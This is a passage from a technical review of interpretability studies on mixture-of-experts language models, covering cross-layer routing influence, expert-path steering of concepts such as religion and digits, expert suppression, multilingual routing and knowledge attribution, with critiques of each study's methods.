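To test whether this influence is causal, Li and colleagues set the output of expert 9 in layer 1 to zero, and the unusual influence of both layers 1 and 4 disappeared. When they instead zeroed expert 14 in layer 4, only a faint trace of layer 1's influence remained. Zeroing another influential expert in layer 1 left the influence of both layers in place. They conclude that expert 9 activates expert 14, and that both must run to have a strong effect from layer 5 onwards. This is direct evidence that experts in different layers depend on each other, but only for one pair in one model.

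Both Qwen3 experts in the table are among the "super experts" whose removal badly damaged the model's performance in mathematics in Su and colleagues' study. Their average influence on routing could come mostly from the few tokens for which they output extremely large values. Li and colleagues exclude the first token of each text from these averages, which removes one likely source of such values. Not all super experts strongly influenced routing. One in DeepSeek-V2-Lite ranked 55th in influence among the 64 experts in its layer.

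In another test, Li and colleagues replaced OLMoE's eighth-ranked expert with the ninth-ranked one, and the overall pattern of influence barely changed. They attribute this to redundancy among the selected experts. But the pattern is an average of variances, so it could stay the same even if many tokens went to different experts. In the models that Xu and colleagues tested, replacing experts usually changed the set of experts chosen in at least one later layer.

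### A layer-lag profile

Layer lag is the distance in layers between a component and the later routing decision that it affects. Li and colleagues don't define a profile of influence by lag, but their measurements can be used to build one. If $V_{c \to \ell}$ is the variance that expert layer $c$ contributes to the scores at layer $\ell$, the profile at lag $d$ is

$$P(d) = \underset{\ell \ge d}{\text{average}}\;\; \frac{V_{\ell - d \,\to\, \ell}}{\sum_{c<\ell} V_{c \to \ell}}$$

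For example, suppose expert layers 0, 1 and 2 contribute variances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the input of the router in layer 3. The shares at lags 3, 2 and 1 are then 10%, 30% and 60%. Averaging the shares at each lag over all routers gives the profile. If the profile falls steeply as the lag grows, routing depends mostly on recent layers, while a flat profile means that contributions from much earlier layers still matter.

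A single average at each lag would hide much of what Li and colleagues found. OLMoE's expert 9 affects the routers in layer 6 (lag 5) and layer 10 (lag 9), so its influence would be spread over many lags. The longest lags also come only from the earliest layers, so a high value there could reflect something special about those layers. It is therefore better to report the profile of averages together with the values for each pair of layers.

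The shares don't split the total variance into parts either, because contributions can cancel each other out. In the four-expert example, the two components have variances of 1.17 and 2.00, but the total scores have a variance of only 1.17.

The profile also counts only direct influence. If expert 9 activates expert 14, which then changes the scores in layer 10, the method attributes that change to expert 14. A profile based on interventions would include such indirect effects. To build one, an experimenter would change a component, rerun the model, and record how often the expert set changes at each lag. Xu and colleagues counted how many later layers changed but didn't break the count down by lag.

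Li and colleagues' check falls between these two approaches. They subtracted each layer 1 expert's contribution from the scores in layers 5, 10 and 15, without rerunning the model, and measured how far the selected experts moved in the ranking. The rank correlation between an expert's variance and this movement was 0.58 to 0.71, so variance is a useful but imperfect guide to direct influence on the ranking.

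Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, built small models in which one part of the lag profile can be computed exactly. Each layer adds an update to a memory of 128 numbers, which the routers read but the experts don't. The memory's contribution to any later routing score is therefore the sum of the contributions from earlier updates. When these contributions are added by absolute value, more than 90% of the total came from updates before the most recent one.

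The full memory was also better than a version that kept only the latest update for predicting the top expert four or eight layers ahead, by 19 percentage points in one model family and 12 in the other. These results show that routers can learn to use old information when given a memory for it, but not how much ordinary routers rely on it. Javat and Kazakov also found that scores based partly on gradients could predict the effects of interventions better than the exact contributions did, so knowing exactly where a score came from does not fully explain what would change it.

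### Aligning the routing signals of different layers

If an early expert can influence many later routers, those routers may read related information. Labzin and colleagues tested this in four models by comparing, across layers, the part of the hidden state that each router can read. They describe this part with one coordinate for each independent direction that affects the choice of experts. The axes are arbitrary, because rotating them and the router's weights together leaves every score unchanged. Two layers could therefore contain the same information but have coordinates that appear unrelated.

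To remove this difference, they rotate each layer's coordinates so that the same tokens end up as close together as possible. If $X_\ell$ contains the coordinates of all tokens at layer $\ell$, they find the rotations $Q_\ell$ (which may include reflections) and a common template $M$ that minimise

$$\sum_\ell \lVert X_\ell Q_\ell - M \rVert^2$$

Labzin and colleagues first centre the coordinates and put each layer on the same overall scale. They then align the layers using rotations, which preserve the distances between tokens, so the procedure can't make two layers match by stretching one of them.

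Suppose the hidden states of two tokens are (3, 1, −1, 3) and (0, 2, −2, 0), and stay the same from one layer to the next. The first layer's router uses the first two numbers as coordinates, (3, 1) and (0, 2), and the second layer's router uses the last two, (−1, 3) and (−2, 0). Rotating each token's first-layer coordinates a quarter-turn counterclockwise gives its second-layer coordinates, so the first layer's coordinates fully predict the second's.

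After alignment, Labzin and colleagues fitted a single linear rule to predict each layer's coordinates from the previous layer's. The table compares the share of variation this rule explained with the shares explained by assuming no change and by fitting a separate rule for each pair of layers.

| Model | No change | One shared rule | A separate rule for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
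| OLMoE | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Phi-tiny | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| IBM model with a shared expert | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

The shared rule achieved 79 to 90% of what the separate rules did. Shuffling the tokens between layers removed nearly all of the benefit of alignment, so the match depended on comparing the same tokens. These results are good evidence that much of the predictable change in routing follows a similar pattern across layers, though the tests used only one collection of text and fairly small models.

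A rule can predict the coordinates well and still miss most of the selected experts. In OLMoE, a version of the rule with two coordinates explained 70% of the variation but recovered only 32% of the selected experts. With all 63 coordinates, the rule explained 49% of the variation and recovered 70% of the experts. The coarse pattern is easiest to predict, but the choice between closely ranked experts depends on finer details.

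### Why the routing signal can change and still be predictable

These results are compatible with *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, which reports that the readable part of the hidden state changes substantially between neighbouring layers. In the example with two tokens, the first token's readable parts at the two layers, (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 3), have a cosine similarity of zero, but a rotation predicts one from the other because the arrangement of the tokens stays the same.

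Probes on the readable part predicted the next layer's top expert only about 35% of the time. Rotation can't explain this, because a trained probe can learn a rotation. The routing signal at each layer is partly carried over and partly new, and the shared rule leaves 29 to 61% of the variation unexplained, which is enough to change many close choices between experts.

Labzin and colleagues also tested whether the model could use predicted routing signals in place of its own. They replaced the signals in a block of consecutive layers and measured how much the loss increased.

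| Model and layers replaced | Signal carried over unchanged | Signal predicted by the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Granite, 9–13 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| OLMoE, 8–9 | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| Phi-tiny, 24–31 | 0.267 | 0.252 |
| Phi-tiny, 22–31 | 0.322 | 0.302 |

The increase in Granite's loss was small only with the alignment; without it, the shared rule raised the loss by 0.112. In Phi-tiny, replacing ten routers raised the loss by 0.302, equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct token by about 26%. The shared rule was only slightly better than carrying the signal over unchanged in Phi-tiny, and it wasn't consistently better in Granite.

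Labzin and colleagues report that errors build up quickly when the model skips its routers repeatedly. This is probably because each prediction starts from the previous one and leaves out what attention and the experts have since added to the hidden state. A wrong choice of expert also changes the hidden state, which can affect later layers even after the normal routers resume. The shared rule therefore describes one or a few steps reasonably well, but it can't replace the routers over many consecutive layers.

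Averaging the router weights across layers, or using the same weights in several layers, also badly damaged the models. Gu and colleagues could share router weights between neighbouring layers because they trained their model that way from the start. In models trained with separate routers, similar routing signals don't make the experts of different layers interchangeable.

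## Whether forcing an expert path changes the output

Athmaram and colleagues forced tokens through a chosen expert at many consecutive layers, mainly in Qwen3-30B-A3B. This is a much stronger intervention than that of Xu and colleagues, who replaced a few experts at one token. It tests the view that paths carry meaning. If a path stands for religion, forcing tokens onto it should make the model more likely to write about religion.

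### Building a path and forcing tokens onto it

The method has three steps:

1. Choose tokens that clearly express a concept, such as "prayer", "scripture" and "faith" for religion. Run each one through the model and record its top-scoring expert at every layer.
2. At each layer, take the expert that came first for the most tokens. If $C$ is the set of chosen tokens and $e_\ell(w)$ is the top expert for token $w$ at layer $\ell$, the target is

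$$j^*_\ell = \underset{j}{\arg\max}\; \bigl|\{\, w \in C : e_\ell(w) = j \,\}\bigr|$$

3. While the model generates text, add a constant $s$ to the target's router score at each steered layer, and let the router choose the other seven experts as usual.

If the top experts for three tokens are 14, 14 and 77 at layer 20, and 9, 52 and 52 at layer 21, the target path runs through experts 14 and 52, although only the second token used both. Real target paths also combine the choices of different tokens. In Qwen3, an average of 64% of a concept's words agreed on the top expert at a given middle layer. If the layers were independent, fewer than one word in a thousand would follow the target path through all 16 layers that Athmaram and colleagues usually steer (16 to 31, with $s = 8$).

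A large change in routing can disturb the output regardless of which experts it promotes. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that random routing noise is enough to lower the rank of the token a model originally preferred. Athmaram and colleagues therefore compare each target path with a random path, which gets the same added constant but uses a randomly drawn expert at each layer. Stricter controls use random experts that run about as often as the target experts, or whose outputs are about as large.

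A path built from religion words might also make the model repeat those words. To rule this out, the researchers build the religion path from Chinese tokens and measure its effect on English words. They also measure its effect on a second list of words that were not used to build the path.

### From Python types to digits

The first experiment uses a colon that introduces a variable's type in Python code. The model normally continues with a type such as "float". Athmaram and colleagues forced the model onto the expert path that a colon takes in clock times, at layers 8 to 39. The share of digits in the text that followed rose from 0.087 to 0.792, compared with 0.018 for a random path.

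That is 44 times the random path's share but only 9 times the unmodified model's, because the random path suppressed digits. By either comparison, forcing the path clearly changed the text. The researchers also tried all six ways of moving a colon from one of its three uses (types, lists and times) to another. In each case, tokens typical of the new use became 2 to 40 times as probable as under a random path.

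It is less clear that the path meant "clock time". The steered model wrote long strings such as 188108824081, which don't read as times of day, so the path may stand for something broader, such as "digits come next".

### Religion words from a Chinese path

For the concept test, Athmaram and colleagues steered 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about", onto the religion path they had built from Chinese tokens. English religion words became 7.1 times as probable as under the random path on the first word list, and 12.4 times as probable on the second. The probability rose on 54 of the 60 prompts for the first list and 57 for the second. The religion path also had a larger effect than each of 30 other random paths. Since Chinese and English words share no tokens, the model can't have been repeating the words that defined the path.

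The text the model wrote hardly changed. The same happened with a path for money. It made money words 3.6 times as probable as the random path did, but they still made up only about 1% of the generated words, no more than under the random path.

Of the nine concepts the researchers tried, only religion and money had strong effects. Law had a weak effect that didn't extend to its second word list, and medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time had no reliable effect. Some paths also made the wrong words more likely. Relative to a random path, the nature path multiplied the odds of religion words by about 5 and cut the odds of nature words by a third. Religion words therefore seem easy to raise in this model, even with a path meant for another concept.

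Athmaram and colleagues tested whether concepts with rarer or more distinctive words were easier to steer, and found a correlation of only 0.11 with each property. But with nine concepts, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. When Ternovtsii and Bilak steered single experts in their small models, the increase in probability ranged from 3% to 453% across ten categories of words.

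### Why probability and text can disagree

A large relative increase in probability can leave the text unchanged if the starting probability is tiny. The religion path raised the total probability of religion words from 0.12% to 0.83%. A model that always writes its most probable token would produce the same words at both levels. If it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, a 20-token continuation would have about a 15% chance of containing a religion word, up from 2%.

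The clock-time path had a much larger absolute effect, giving nearly half of the next-token probability to clock-time tokens. This difference may be enough to explain why digits appeared in the text and religion words didn't. Athmaram and colleagues favour another explanation, based on experiments that steered only part of the generation, in which digits make further digits likely but concept words don't make further concept words likely. Both explanations could be true, and testing a concept path strong enough to give religion words half of the probability would help to distinguish them.

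Measuring only the text would have missed the effect on religion words, and measuring only probabilities would have suggested that the model was starting to write about religion. The same problem arises with steering that adds a direction to the hidden state. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) finds that the effects of this steering on multiple-choice answers don't always carry over to open-ended text. Steering for and against sycophancy moved the scores of written answers in the expected directions, but steering either for or against hallucination raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08.

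### How the effect depends on many layers

Athmaram and colleagues found a 2- to 4-fold effect when they steered only the few experts that a concept's Chinese and English words had in common, and a 17- to 28-fold effect when they steered the whole middle band of layers. They conclude that the effect comes from many layers together, so steering a few cross-language "concept experts" misses most of it.

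Many small, independent contributions could produce this result. If steering each layer multiplied the odds of a concept's words by 1.2, steering 4 layers would double the odds and steering 16 would multiply them by 18. The comparison is good evidence that the effect is spread across layers, but it doesn't show that the experts have to run in sequence. One test would be to steer each half of the band separately and check whether the two effects, in log-odds, add up to the effect of steering the whole band. The comparison also doesn't show that the shared experts are individually weaker than the others, because there were fewer of them. A fairer comparison would steer the same number of experts, chosen at random from the path.

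The effect also depended on which layers they steered. Applying the clock-time path to the middle layers gave clock-time tokens a probability of 0.418, compared with 0.076 for the early layers and 0.088 for the late ones. For religion, Athmaram and colleagues compared windows of eight layers each, so the middle windows didn't contain more layers than the others. Steering the two middle windows raised religion words to 3.5 and 8.4 times their level under the random path, and steering the other windows had no effect.

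Another kind of routing change has its largest effect at the end of the model. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the expert set at one layer with 32 alternative sets of the same size, drawn from the 32 highest-scoring experts. They used correct solutions to mathematics problems and measured the probability the model gave to each solution's next token. In Qwen3's last layer, the alternatives gave about 79% of tokens an average probability above 90%, and for these tokens even the best alternative barely improved on the normal set. Another 7% of tokens had an average of at most 50%, and for these the best alternative raised the probability from 40.2% to 60.6%. That gain of 20.4 percentage points was larger than the gains of 12.8 points in the middle of the model and 11.4 in the first layer.

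Choosing the best of 32 alternatives exaggerates these gains, since some would do better by chance. But the experiment changes which experts are selected without adding anything to the router scores, so it shows that the choice of experts can matter at fairly ordinary gate weights. It also suggests that the neutral prompts in the religion test were favourable cases, because many words could follow "Let me tell you about".

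The two results on depth may differ because of how the target path is built. Athmaram and colleagues recorded the experts that ran on words such as "prayer". By the last layers, those experts are probably helping to predict the word after "prayer", which may not be religious. Recording the experts that run on the word just before a religion word might give a path that works better in the late layers.

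### Expert identity and gate weight

Without steering, the top-ranked expert in Qwen3 has a gate weight of about 0.42. The added constant raises the target's weight to about 0.96, leaving 0.04 for the other seven experts combined. The larger weight strongly affects the output, even when the expert's rank stays the same. With $s = 6$, the clock-time experts already ranked first at every steered layer, yet increasing $s$ to 8 raised the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457.

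Athmaram and colleagues therefore put the religion expert into the selected set at lower weights. The model then rescaled the weights, so the expert received more weight than they had set. The last column gives the probability of religion words relative to that in the unmodified model, with 95% intervals.

| Weight set | Weight received | Religion words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.27 | 0.95 (0.49 to 1.81) |
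| 0.42 | 0.55 | 3.45 (1.44 to 9.82) |

The formula for the gate weights rescales them, so if the other seven experts' weights add up to 0.34, an expert set to 0.42 receives 0.42/0.76, or 0.55. The condition meant to match a natural top-ranked expert therefore gave the target somewhat more weight than such an expert normally gets. The effect vanished at a set weight of 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, even though the expert received about twice that much. On the second word list, the 0.42 condition gave a 2.91-fold increase, but the interval ran from 0.76 to 5.52, so there may have been no effect.

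A random expert did not raise religion words above their normal level at any weight. Under full steering, the religion path beat random experts that run equally often by a factor of 3.7 on the first word list and 7.4 on the second. Against experts with equally large outputs, the factors were 6.6 and 1.5. Athmaram and colleagues conclude that the choice of expert determines which words become more likely, and its weight determines how much more likely they become. The controls support this well for religion in Qwen3, though the factor of 1.5 suggests that output size explains part of the increase on the second list.

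In a companion paper, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), Ternovtsii and Bilak report that small models with five different routing designs reached nearly the same quality. Training can apparently fit experts to many routing schemes, but swapping experts in a finished model still changes its output.

### Uneven results in other models

Athmaram and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment in three other models. The table shows how many of six concepts had their own path, and how probable religion words were compared with a random path.

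| Model | Concepts with their own path | Religion words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 | 7.1 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 3.2 |
| OLMoE | 6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5 | 0.2 |

They suggest that steering depends on whether a concept has its own path. The table gives this little support, because OLMoE has a separate path for every concept and barely steers, while Qwen1.5-MoE has only three separate paths and steers better. They describe DeepSeek-V2-Lite as showing no effect, but religion words were only a fifth as probable as under the random path. They think the model's shared experts and fine-grained routing may prevent any single expert from concentrating a concept. But the models also differ in size and training data, so it is hard to know which difference matters.

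Part of OLMoE's weak response comes from the intervention itself, which more than doubles the total weight of the selected experts. With the original method, forcing the clock-time path had no effect on the share of digits. When Athmaram and colleagues kept the total weight at its natural level, the share rose from 0.043 to 0.281, although only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. Forcing the religion path still didn't make religion words more likely than normal. Their probability was 0.30% on the target path, 0.23% on the random path and 0.32% in the unmodified model, so the target path only disrupted them less than the random path did. Any effect reported as a multiple of the random path's therefore also needs to be compared with the unmodified model.

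### Suppressing experts to shorten reasoning

Suppressing experts provides stronger evidence that routing can change the meaning of generated text. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) used a language model to label each sentence of a model's reasoning as one of six behaviours, such as planning, execution (deriving a new result) or reflection (checking earlier work). They looked for experts that ran more often during one behaviour than overall, then lowered those experts' router scores so that other experts ran instead.

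Across four models and four problem sets, the best edits shortened the output by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. Suppressing the same number of random experts made the output longer in 14 of the 16 cases. The random experts were probably less active to begin with, but that would only explain a weaker effect, and this one was usually in the opposite direction.

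The experts' labels were a poor guide to the effect of suppressing them. On 100 mathematics problems in Qwen3-30B-A3B, suppressing 200 planning experts shortened the output by 22%, while suppressing reflection experts lengthened it by 5%, even though the models kept checking answers they had already found. With its planning experts suppressed, the model still planned, but its plans were more often to wrap up. In Qwen3.6, the researchers regenerated the text from 314 points after the first answer. With normal routing, the next plan opened a new line of thought in 23 cases and wrapped up in 23. With the planning experts suppressed, it opened a new line in 11 cases and wrapped up in 68.

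### Whether the model uses these paths naturally

Forcing a path shows that it can change the output, but not that the model relies on it when it writes about religion unprompted. Removing an expert that the model selected itself comes closer to testing this. Athmaram and colleagues tried it, but their results were inconclusive.

The steered states are also far from normal. Even when steering preserved the total weight, the unmodified OLMoE model gave tokens in the digit-steered text a geometric mean probability of about 0.3%, compared with 45% for tokens in its own text.

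An intervention can produce unnatural states even when each of its parts is natural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with states that fill a circle. On a circle of radius 1 centred on zero, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the edge, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside. A target path similarly combines the most common expert at each layer, and the added constant pushes the result further from anything the model normally computes. Such a state can activate a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that produces the expected answer but plays no role in processing ordinary text.

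Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this can happen by planting pathways in four dense models. The pathways stayed inactive on every normal test prompt. They then searched for a direction in the hidden state that switches the model's answer, for example from "he" to "she". When the planted pathways were of a kind visible in single neurons, 81 to 100% of the search's successes on the he/she task relied mainly on them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. A restricted version of the search produced more suspicious cases in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task.

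Athmaram and colleagues took the path from the model's own processing of religion words rather than searching for whatever experts would produce them, which makes an accidental hidden pathway less likely. Liu and Chen propose a check that could be adapted to test this directly. After forcing the path, an experimenter would keep every later neuron within its range on ordinary religious text. If religion words stayed more probable, the effect would be less likely to depend on unnatural activity, but the check often misses pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range.

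### Changing the output without changing the routing

A model's behaviour can also change a lot while its routing stays fixed. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) adds a vector to the hidden state after removing the part of the vector that would change the router's scores. In the earlier example, the router had weight vectors (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), and the hidden state was (5, 1, 10). Suppose an experimenter wants to add (3, 1, 2). The part that would change the scores is (2, 2, 0), so RARE adds only (1, −1, 2). The hidden state becomes (6, 0, 12), and the scores are still 6 and −6.

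The change can still become readable to later routers once other layers have processed it. Zhang and colleagues correct for this at the layers where routing would shift most. They first run the unmodified model and save its hidden state $u_0$ at each of those layers. In the edited run, where the hidden state is $u'$, they keep only the unreadable part of the difference:

$$\tilde u = u_0 + (u' - u_0)_{\text{unread}}$$

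The router scores at these layers then match the original run exactly. At other layers the routing may still change somewhat.

On average across six mixture-of-experts models, this raised the share of questions on which the model preferred a truthful answer from 41.0% to 58.6%. In a second test, the researchers tried to replace one fact with a false one. The share of cases in which the model preferred the new answer rose from 16.8% to 96.3%. But the edit also affected neighbouring facts, and the share that stayed intact fell from 85.0% to 22.9%. Both tests compare the probabilities of given answers, so on their own they don't show what the models would write.

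Zhang and colleagues also found that routing depended more on the content of a request than on how the model responded to it. Switching between coding and translation requests changed the routing much more than adding a prefix that altered the response to the same request. They suggest that the router selects the skills needed for a request, while the hidden state determines what the model does with them.

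This is compatible with the effects of forcing a path, because an expert's output depends both on which expert runs and on the hidden state it receives. But if the same experts can support both a true answer and a false one, the path alone doesn't determine the answer. To compare the influence of the experts with that of the hidden states in ordinary text, an experimenter could take a religious prompt and a neutral one and run each prompt's hidden states through its own experts and through the other prompt's experts, at natural gate weights.

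## How routing roles change with depth

A result from one layer may not hold at another, because experts at different depths receive different information and have different numbers of layers after them. Steering concepts in Qwen3-30B-A3B worked from the middle layers but not from the early or late ones, while removing experts from OLMoE did the most damage in layer 15, its last. An expert in the first layer receives a hidden state that holds little more than the token and some context, and many later layers can compensate if it is removed. The output of an expert in the last layer affects the next-token prediction almost directly, and no later expert can correct it.

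The same layer number can also fall at different depths in different models. Counting from zero, layer 15 is the last of OLMoE's 16 layers, but it is two thirds of the way through gpt-oss-20b (24 layers) and a third of the way through Qwen3-30B-A3B (48 layers). Layers can be compared across models by relative depth, which is a layer's position, counted from one, divided by the number of layers.

Some effects may still depend on the number of layers rather than the fraction of the model's depth. In OLMoE, the token's embedding strongly influenced only the first two of 16 routers, or 12.5%. It is an open question whether that influence would reach two routers or six in a 48-layer model.

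### How routing differs between languages

Translations help to separate the content of a text from its wording. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, ran translated sentences in English and 12 other languages through Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE and Phi-3.5-MoE, a model with 32 layers that runs 2 of 16 experts per token. For each sentence and layer, they average the router's probabilities over all tokens, which gives a distribution $q$ over the $N$ experts. They then compare the English distribution $q$ with the translation's distribution $q'$:

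$$D = \frac{H(m) - \bar H}{\log N - \bar H}, \qquad m = \frac{q + q'}{2}, \qquad \bar H = \frac{H(q) + H(q')}{2}$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and the denominator adjusts for how concentrated the routing is. In a layer with four experts, suppose the English sentence splits its weight evenly between experts 1 and 2. $D$ is 0.5 if the translation uses experts 2 and 3 equally, and 1 if it uses experts 3 and 4 equally.

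Routing for other languages diverged strongly from routing for English in the first and last layers and only weakly in between. This U-shaped pattern was clearest in Qwen3. OLMoE, which was trained mainly on English text, showed it clearly only for French and Chinese. Phi-3.5-MoE did not follow the pattern in its first two layers, and its first layer sent every language to the same few experts.

The adjustment for concentration could exaggerate the early side of the U, because early routers spread their weight more evenly, which makes the denominator smaller. But Chen, Cai and colleagues found the same shape in Qwen3 by counting selected experts, without this adjustment (*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, 2026).

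Routing in the middle layers varies little between languages, but it does vary between subjects. Bandarkar and colleagues compared mathematical and medical text with general English text and found that routing differed most in the middle layers, although this pattern was weaker than the one for languages.

Bandarkar and colleagues also found that models performed better in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. The correlation between divergence from English routing and accuracy on a reading test was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers, and between −0.40 and −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b's. Languages related to English could have both similar routing and better results for other reasons, though the researchers think this explains only a small part of the pattern.

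### Steering the middle layers towards experts used for English

To test whether the routing itself matters, Bandarkar and colleagues looked for task experts, which run much more often on English mathematics or medical text than on general text. They then raised these experts' router scores in the middle layers while the model answered questions in other languages. In most cases they added half the standard deviation of the layer's scores, but in two cases they set the expert's score to the layer's maximum. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for languages other than English.

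| Model | Steered layers | Maths, normal | Maths, steered | Medicine, normal | Medicine, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8–35 of 48 | 76.4 | 78.0 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 8–17 of 32 | 57.5 | 58.9 | 57.8 | 58.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4–19 of 24 | 68.9 | 71.5 | 63.8 | 64.5 |

The mathematics test, MGSM, had 250 problems per language, and the medical test had 420 questions. The researchers steered between 2 and 23 experts in each case. Accuracy in English changed by between −2.4 and +0.7 points, so the steering didn't simply make the models better at the tasks. This fits the idea that, for questions in other languages, the models underuse experts that they already use for English questions.

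The gains are small and uneven. Swahili mathematics in gpt-oss-20b rose from 52.4% to 62.0%, but Thai mathematics in Qwen3 fell from 84.8% to 80.4%. The researchers tuned the choice of experts and the steering strength for each model, so the gains are somewhat overstated if they tuned on the questions used to measure them.

According to Bandarkar and colleagues, steering layers even slightly outside these ranges significantly lowered performance, but they give no figures for the losses. Chen and colleagues give figures for a related method in Qwen3. They raised the scores of experts that English and Chinese share, with larger increases for those more strongly associated with the target language. On the easier problems of PolyMath, a multilingual mathematics test, steering towards English in layers 10 to 39 (counted from zero) raised average accuracy in six languages from 80.8% to 82.7%. Steering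 the early layers instead lowered it to 79.6%, and steering the late layers lowered it to 79.7%.

Swahili gained 7.2 points, nearly two thirds of the total improvement. The other five languages gained 0.8 points on average. The comparison between depths may also favour the middle layers, because Chen and colleagues report their main results at the best steering strength. If they had chosen the best strength separately for the early and late layers, a strength of zero would have avoided any loss, so those tests probably used a strength chosen for the middle layers.

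The two studies draw the boundary in different places. In the same model, Chen and colleagues extend steering five layers past the point where Bandarkar and colleagues stop, and still get a gain. The boundary may therefore depend on which experts the researchers steer and how strongly.

### Masking the experts of one language

Chen and colleagues also barred the router from selecting language-exclusive experts in five early, five middle or five late layers of Qwen3. They call an expert exclusive to a language if it is among the 15 most used for that language in its layer and the language accounts for more than 40% of its use across ten languages. The table gives percentages on MGSM. The averages cover eight languages, each tested with its own exclusive experts masked.

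| Masked layers | Average accuracy | Average in the right language | Swahili accuracy | French accuracy | French answers in French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 90.9 | 54.8 | 86.4 | 88.0 |
| 0–4 | 73.1 | 92.0 | 6.8 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| 22–26 | 83.6 | 90.6 | 48.0 | 86.4 | 88.4 |
| 43–47 | 78.4 | 56.9 | 20.4 | 88.0 | 3.6 |

When the early experts were masked, the model still answered in the right language but often misread the problem, especially in Swahili and Bengali. When the late experts were masked, the model solved slightly more French problems but almost never answered in French. The late experts seem to control the language of the answer more than the mathematics, at least for French.

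As a control, the researchers measured how masking one language's experts affected other languages. The effect was small on average, but masking Bengali's early experts lowered Swahili accuracy from 54.8% to 34.4%, and masking Swahili's lowered Bengali accuracy from 84.8% to 72.8%. Some experts identified as exclusive to one language therefore serve both Bengali and Swahili, which have less training data than the other languages.

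Masking language-specific experts in the middle layers has a small effect, but this may be because it removes fewer experts there. Chen and colleagues had already found that these layers contain the fewest exclusive experts. Masking the same number of experts at each depth, or experts with the same total routing weight, would test whether the middle layers are less sensitive to the loss of language-specific experts.

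### Where the right answer gains probability

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, compare layers by how much they raise the probability of a correct answer. They use prompts about simple facts, such as "The capital of Canada is the city of". For expert $i$ with input $u$ and gate weight $g_i$, the score is

$$I_i = \log p\bigl(x \mid u + g_i E_i(u)\bigr) - \log p(x \mid u)$$

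where $p(x \mid \cdot)$ is the probability of the right token $x$ when the logit lens decodes that hidden state. If an expert's output raises the probability of "Ottawa" from 2% to 6%, its score is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Li and colleagues apply the same calculation to attention and to the feed-forward networks of dense models.

One preprint describes a "mid-activation, late-amplification" pattern in mixture-of-experts models, in which the early layers screen experts, the middle layers activate those relevant to the task, and the late layers refine the answer together. It reports that layers 1 to 13 of Qwen1.5-MoE contribute 6.1% of the total gain from the model's experts, layers 14 to 19 43.5%, and layers 20 to 24 50.4%.

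The preprint's figures for six models suggest that the late peak has little to do with experts. The relative depths below are the average peak layer divided by the number of layers. For Qwen1.5-7B this gives 85%, although the preprint reports 90%.

| Model | Layers | Peak layer | Relative depth of peak | Total feed-forward gain | Gain per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 16 | 13.5 | 85% | 4.98 | 0.311 |
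| Qwen1.5-MoE | 24 | 20.4 | 85% | 7.36 | 0.307 |
| Mixtral | 32 | 26.7 | 83% | 6.79 | 0.212 |
| Mistral-7B (dense) | 32 | 26.6 | 83% | 6.74 | 0.211 |
| Qwen1.5-7B (dense) | 32 | 27.1 | 85% | 6.49 | 0.203 |
| Llama-7B (dense) | 32 | 24.8 | 78% | 5.16 | 0.161 |

The peak layers of OLMoE and Mixtral are 13 layers apart but at nearly the same relative depth, which is a good reason to compare models by relative depth. Dense models peak at about the same depth, however, so late amplification isn't specific to routing. The preprint also reports that OLMoE gets only 12.5% of its gain after layer 12, which is hard to reconcile with an average peak at layer 13.5.

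Mixture-of-experts models are 31% more efficient per layer according to the published abstract, and 37% according to the preprint. This measure divides the total gain by the number of layers, which favours shallow models. OLMoE has the lowest total gain in the table but the highest gain per layer. Mixtral and its dense relative Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers, have almost identical total and per-layer gains.

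The method may also exaggerate the importance of late layers, because it credits an expert only for information that the output matrix can already read. Suppose the probability of "Ottawa" depends only on the first number in the hidden state. A middle-layer expert recognises Canada and writes this into the second number, and a late expert uses the second number to raise the first. The method gives the late expert all the credit, although removing either expert would stop the model from predicting "Ottawa".

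To find out what directs the routing, Li and colleagues suppressed one attention head (one of the parallel parts of attention) in layer 19 of Qwen1.5-MoE. The average gate probability of the top four experts fell by 54%, and the model's score on the facts fell by 29%. This supports the claim that attention helps to select later experts. In another example, they trace an expert in layer 21 to a head in layer 22, but that head can't be the cause because the model computes layer 21 first.

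### Blocking ten experts in two models

Li and colleagues conclude that depth makes a model more robust. They blocked the ten routed experts that each model selected most often for a type of fact, and measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The preprint gives these results:

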